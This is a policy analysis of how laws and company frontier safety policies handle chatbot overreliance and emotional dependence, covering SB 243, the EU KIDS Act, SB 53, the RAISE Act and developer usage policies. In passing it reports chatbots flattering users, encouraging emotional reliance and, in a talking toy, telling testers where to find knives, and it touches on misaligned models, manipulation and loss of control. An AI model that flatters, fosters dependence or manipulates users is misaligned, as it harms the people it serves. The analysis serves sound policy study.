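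The evidence on break reminders comes mostly from products other than companion chatbots. Internal TikTok documents, which NPR reported on in 2024, showed that a prompt after 60 minutes cut teenagers' average use from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. In a 2015 study of online slot machines, Auer and Griffiths compared two pop-up messages that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. Players immediately ended only 0.67 percent of sessions after a simple message and 1.39 percent after a message with more information about their behaviour.

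Break reminders might work better on chatbot users who have lost track of time than on slot machine players. But with SB 243's three-hour interval, many heavy users may never see one. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for 50 minutes at a time, five times a day, spends more than four hours a day with it but never has a three-hour session. Whether that teenager is due a reminder depends on what counts as a "continuing" interaction, which SB 243 does not define.

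The low success rate of reminders also makes the right to sue less useful. A Californian who sues has to show an injury that resulted from the violation. If a reminder would have ended only one or two sessions in 100, a family would struggle to prove that a missing reminder more likely than not caused a particular injury. They would have a better chance with a missing crisis referral, if they could show that the person would have used it.

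Referrals have the best evidence of the three measures, though their effect depends on how companies present them. In a 2019 trial on the peer support platform Koko, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock compared an ordinary crisis referral with one that also addressed common reasons for not seeking help. People who received the second version were 23 percent more likely to report using a crisis service. SB 243 would accept either version. It also does not require companies to check whether repeated referrals still have any effect. This is a serious gap, since OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times.

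A warning can help a company in court even if it changes nobody's behaviour. The company can cite it as evidence of care, or argue that the user chose to ignore it. SB 243 limits this by stating that its duties are in addition to those under other laws, so showing the required notices does not make an operator immune from a negligence or product liability claim, though a jury may still count them in the operator's favour.

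### Proposals for a duty of care

Lawmakers could instead require companies to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, and leave them to work out how. A discussion draft that US Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would place this duty on AI developers when they design, develop and operate their systems. A company that displayed every required reminder could still breach the duty if its own data showed that children were ignoring the reminders.

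A duty of care would give companies less certainty, because "reasonable care" is much harder to check than whether a notice appears every three hours. Small companies might respond by copying the largest ones. A duty of care also works best when someone can see the company's data, and a regulator is more likely to have that access than a parent is.

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, combines a broad duty with specific rules. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that providers of companion and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small businesses, keep monitoring them afterwards.

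The specific rules concern defaults. A chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game could not turn on automatically or appear prominently to minors, which would rule out much of what Utah alleges about My AI. Chatbots also could not, by default, use what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, a danger the chatbot could miss the next morning if it couldn't use the earlier conversation.

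The broad duty is harder to apply because the line between attachment and dependency is unclear and may differ between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old. Dependency can also develop over months without any single message looking harmful, so a short test before release could easily miss it.

The proposal does not expressly address how companies train models, although training can make a chatbot consistently agreeable and affectionate. If Company B built a companion app on Company A's model, Company B would have to prevent "system behaviours" that it could only partly control. It could turn off memory and write a stricter system prompt. If the model still told a child that it had missed them, Company B would have to add a filter, find another model or keep children out.

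## What frontier safety policies leave out

The EU KIDS Act would make chatbot companies assess the risk of emotional dependence before release. The largest developers already assess their models before release under published rules called frontier safety policies, but these are meant to prevent disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that have published such a policy in its 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

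### The risks each policy covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for capabilities that could let a model contribute to severe harm. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and also during development if the model reaches a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

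Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works in much the same way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists thresholds but relies more on Risk Reports, in which the company explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their catastrophic risks.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research |
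| What prompts an assessment | A new frontier model, a big advance in agents, or a change that makes earlier safety reports inapplicable | A new frontier model, or a later version with materially greater capabilities | The calendar (every three to six months), or a significantly more capable model |
| Overreliance and emotional dependence | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| Manipulation | Removed in April 2025 | An "exploratory" threshold for large-scale misuse | Only as evidence that a model may be misaligned |

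All three companies acknowledge other risks and deal with them elsewhere. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind points to Google's wider responsibility practices. OpenAI says it handles persuasion through its Model Spec, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

Of these substitutes, a usage policy mostly covers what customers may do with a model, and the Model Spec describes how a model should behave. Neither commits the company to testing a notification or a default setting before switching it on.

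### Why a new feature may not trigger an assessment

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It assesses a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if that could undermine the case for considering the model's risks acceptable. A company following this policy might add memory, a warmer voice and late-night notifications to a model it has already tested, and switch them all on by default. The notifications would not prompt another assessment, because they do not create a new version of the model. The voice might, if the company had to train the model to produce it.

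Anthropic covers all its publicly released models in each Risk Report, so a report would come out within months of new app features. But the report would concern weapons, sabotage by misaligned models and automated research, so it could list no problems even if an app was making its users dependent.

OpenAI's rules come closest to covering product changes, because they list "significant new features" among the changes that can bring an existing model back under its framework. But a feature counts only if it makes the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable", and those reports cover only the tracked risks. Letting customers fine-tune a model could qualify, because they might train away its refusals, but a message that brings a lonely teenager back to the app at midnight would not. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

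Changing the trigger would not be enough, because the tests are meant to measure the most that a determined attacker could get from a model. OpenAI uses the most capable settings, the best supporting software, and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. This is sensible for weapons, but overreliance depends on what ordinary people do with the default settings. If Snap had put My AI at the bottom of the chat list instead of the top, the underlying model would have scored the same on a bioweapons test.

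### Three launches

In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's past conversations, and in June it gave free users a lighter version. It announced both as product updates, without a system card, the safety document that usually accompanies a new model. The Raines allege in their lawsuit that persistent memory is a defect, and Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles were associated with more flattery in some models. OpenAI's framework covers dangers such as help with building weapons, and remembering a user's worries isn't one of them, so the company could follow the framework fully without examining the feature's effect on dependence.

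Voice got more scrutiny. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, reported a persuasion study with more than 3,800 participants. Spoken conversations with the model shifted political opinions 65 percent as much as conversations with a human did. It also warned that a human-like voice could encourage emotional reliance, and quoted a tester who told the model, "This is our last day together." So a company can study how an interface affects people and publish the results. But voice arrived with a new model, and persuasion was still one of OpenAI's tracked risks, a category the company dropped eight months later.

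The framework can work quickly for a risk it covers, as a cybersecurity finding in August 2026 shows. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes several days of tests on Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI concluded one night that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and told the public the next day. If a model reaches that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards, but no finding about emotional dependence, however bad, would trigger that requirement.

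### What happened to manipulation

The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion. Its Critical threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had removed the category and no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

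The blogger thezvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a societal response does not excuse OpenAI from doing its own part. The objection is fair, but restoring the category would do little for people harmed by overreliance, because a chatbot can keep a lonely person talking for four hours a day without being persuasive enough to convince almost anyone of anything.

Google DeepMind introduced a manipulation threshold in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed its own. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale.

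Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold is the best counterexample to the claim that frontier safety policies leave out AI's effects on people's minds, but it has two limits. First, Google DeepMind classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as "threat actors" using a model to cause harm, and a company that designs its own app to keep people talking is not obviously a threat actor. Second, the threshold covers only severe harm. Google DeepMind has added a lower level for significant but less than severe harm from weapons and misalignment, but not yet for manipulation.

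Google DeepMind (2026) describes research methods that could be useful well beyond the threshold. Researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to material without AI, a model told to steer them, or a model not explicitly told to do so. Afterwards, the researchers measure the participants' attitudes again and observe how they act. They record both how often the model attempts manipulation and how well it works. A company could use the same design to compare two interfaces on one set of weights, counting how often people accept a wrong answer with each.

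Anthropic mentions manipulation in the context of sabotage. To show that a model won't sabotage its developer or a government, a company might need evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive or manipulate users. Finding such a tendency could help protect users too, but a misleading green tick in an app can encourage overreliance even if the model has no such tendency.

### Tests for emotional reliance

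Companies also work on these harms outside their frontier policies. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a launch. In October 2025 it announced it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It reported that in an automated evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 97 percent of the updated GPT-5's answers met its standard, compared with 50 percent for the previous version.

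OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time.

The improvement from 50 to 97 percent is large, although OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test. The test examines what the model says to someone who is already attached to it, so it would not reveal whether a new default had doubled the number of attached users. And because OpenAI runs the test for new models, a change to the interface alone would not trigger it, which is also true of the frontier policies.

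The Model Spec also addresses emotional reliance, in a section added in October 2025 that tells models to respect people's real-world ties and avoid encouraging isolation or reliance on the assistant. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency and care, and removed much of its detailed style guidance. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

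Guiding the model by values like care probably helps in conversations that no rule anticipated. It may also make OpenAI harder to hold to account, because an outsider can check a chat log against a specific rule more easily than against a value. The values also guide only the model. If ChatGPT gently suggests calling a friend and the app then sends three notifications, the product has worked against the Model Spec even though the model followed it.

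Some companies test interface changes thoroughly. Anthropic measured how often people stopped dangerous commands before it explained why Claude Code would, by default, no longer ask them to approve most actions. It published the numbers, though its frontier policy did not require the study.

### The case for staying with catastrophes

There are good reasons to keep overreliance out of these policies. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important rather than expand "to address every obligation we face". OpenAI sets a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. A committee that must review every notification may have less time for a bioweapons test. The remedies also differ, because halting development makes sense if a model could help start a pandemic, but a company can usually fix a bad default in an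 afternoon.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The path to harm must be plausible, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe, not possible before frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Emotional dependence has a plausible path to harm but fails the last criterion, because it develops over months and a company can intervene. Whether it is new is debatable, since people became attached to television characters and online games long before chatbots.

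Severity is less clear than it looks, because a small risk to each person can add up:

extra deaths = number of users × extra risk per user

If a feature with 500 million users raised each user's yearly risk of death by one in 100,000, it would cause 5,000 extra deaths a year. That would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which does not require the deaths to come from a single event. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that any chatbot feature has such an effect.

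It would be nearly impossible to find out before a launch. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need roughly

people per group = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the feature. If the feature raised the yearly risk from 10 to 11 in 100,000, each group would need about 16 million people for a year. Nobody could ethically run that trial to see who died.

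A more common warning sign would be much easier to measure. If the feature raised the share of users showing heightened attachment by the same proportion, from 0.15 to 0.165 percent, a test would need about 1.1 million people in each group to detect the increase. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run that test while releasing the feature gradually, and stop the release if the share rose.

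This suggests that overreliance needs its own policy, with a different kind of threshold. A change in the product would trigger the policy, and the company would keep measuring overreliance after release. The policy should borrow the public commitments in frontier policies, such as a limit set in advance and a named person who must act when the company crosses it. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance are a start, but a company can change an internal test without announcing it. Anthropic has to publish any change to its frontier policy and record what is different.

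### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

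The words "single incident" exclude the 5,000 deaths in the example above, which would be 5,000 separate incidents with one death each. None would involve a weapon, a cyberattack or a model out of control. California's definition cannot cover a slightly dangerous feature with an enormous number of users, even if OpenAI's own definition of severe harm could in theory.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public cannot see these reports. A death like Adam Raine's would not normally count as such an incident. California addresses chatbots and suicide in a separate law, SB 243.

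New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Legislators originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, then agreed to amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also applies to the companies that develop the most powerful models, so Company B in the symptom app example would have no duties under either law. Company A might have duties, but they would not cover its customers' screens.

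### The EU code of practice

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is voluntary, and companies can use it to show they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it complies with SB 53 and the EU code. The framework therefore includes manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not. It sets three tiers of risk each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". Its definition of manipulation centres on influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns, so a companion app that makes its users dependent would not fit easily.

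OpenAI argues that monitoring a product after release is often a better defence against manipulation than testing the model beforehand. This is probably right, and it applies even more strongly to overreliance. The argument also makes the lack of tiers harder to defend, because monitoring needs a level at which the company will act. A company could set one for the share of users in distress or the number who stay up all night.

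The EU rules have a better trigger for product changes than the American ones. OpenAI says it will update its report on a model if its grounds for accepting the model's risks are materially undermined, for example because the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". A new memory feature could meet that condition without any change to the weights. But the risk would still have to be systemic, which in practice mostly means one of the four listed risks.

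The EU's incident reporting rules are broader. Under the AI Act, a single death or serious harm to one person's health counts as a serious incident, and providers of the most powerful models must report such incidents to the AI Office. If a chatbot's design contributed to a suicide in Europe, its developer might have to report the death, even though it never had to assess the risk beforehand. How often developers report such deaths will depend on how readily they accept that their model played a part.

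### Usage policies and developer terms

A model developer can pass duties to application builders by contract. Under Anthropic's Usage Policy of September 2025, businesses whose consumer products give advice in areas such as health, law and finance must have a qualified professional review the content before it reaches the customer, and must disclose that AI helped produce it. Businesses that run public-facing chatbots must also tell users that they are talking to AI.

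OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit tailored medical or legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Google's terms for developers using Gemini have gone further, banning its use for medical advice and in apps aimed at people under 18.

Company B would break Anthropic's rule by running its symptom app as described. To comply, it would need a clinician to check each answer before the patient saw it. The green tick would then be accurate, but the app would be much slower. OpenAI's phrase "appropriate involvement" is less specific. Company B might argue that a doctor's approval of the app's general design was enough, and a patient would have no way to know whether OpenAI had accepted that argument.

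These terms contain few requirements about the interface. A builder may have to disclose that AI is involved, but the general rules don't require it to keep the model's caveats, show uncertainty honestly, or measure how often users accept wrong answers. A developer could add such requirements, but might hesitate because of the American rule on component manufacturers.

Enforcement is also limited by what a developer can see. The developer can see the patient's question and the model's answer in the requests that pass through its servers, but somebody has to open the app to find out that Company B deleted half the answer before displaying it. A developer that relies on automated monitoring will therefore catch a customer who asks for malware more easily than one who hides a warning.

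In one of the clearest cases, the consumer group PIRG reported in November 2025 that Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy and running on GPT-4o, had told testers where to find knives and discussed sexual topics. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. Suspension is a powerful penalty, since the toy can't talk without a model, and OpenAI imposed it much faster than a court could have. But it came after outsiders had tested the toy, and FoloToy was selling the bear again within weeks.

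Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer who reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with its frontier policy. The company could extend this kind of review to cover overreliance when a partner serves children or patients, though it would be impractical for thousands of small customers.

An injured person usually can't sue to enforce a usage policy, because the contract is between the developer and the builder. In court, the policy is mainly useful as evidence. If the developer banned unreviewed medical advice, the builder would struggle to claim that it didn't know of the danger. The ban would also count against the developer if it knew that the builder was ignoring the ban and kept taking its money.

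### What the largest companies disclose about overreliance

Most businesses that offer AI to the public have no frontier safety policy, so outsiders have to look for other signs that these businesses take overreliance seriously. Saeri and colleagues searched annual reports, AI policies and other public documents from 200 large companies, including the 100 largest in the world by market value. They checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, including "overreliance and unsafe use".

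Only 6 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the risk of overreliance, while 41 acknowledged discrimination. The researchers estimate that 1.5 percent of the 1,000 largest acknowledged overreliance, with a plausible range of 0.6 to 5.5 percent. Even in the sectors that experts had judged extremely vulnerable to overreliance, only 13 percent of the top 100 companies acknowledged it. The experts gave businesses that deploy AI an average score of 4.1 out of 5 for their responsibility to address this risk.

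A company could count as acknowledging a risk by mentioning it in one sentence, with no plan to reduce it. The researchers also found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported at least one measure to reduce risks. But the companies rarely explained which risk a measure was for, so readers can't tell from these documents how many companies have measures against overreliance.

Silence doesn't prove neglect, since a bank may train its staff to question a chatbot's answers without mentioning it in an annual report. Some companies may also stay silent for fear that plaintiffs would quote them in court. The sample includes only publicly listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and the researchers collected most of the documents in early 2026.

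Saeri and colleagues recommend asking companies to state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. If a hospital group had to name overreliance as a risk and describe how it addressed it, a patient's lawyer could compare that description with what was on the screen.
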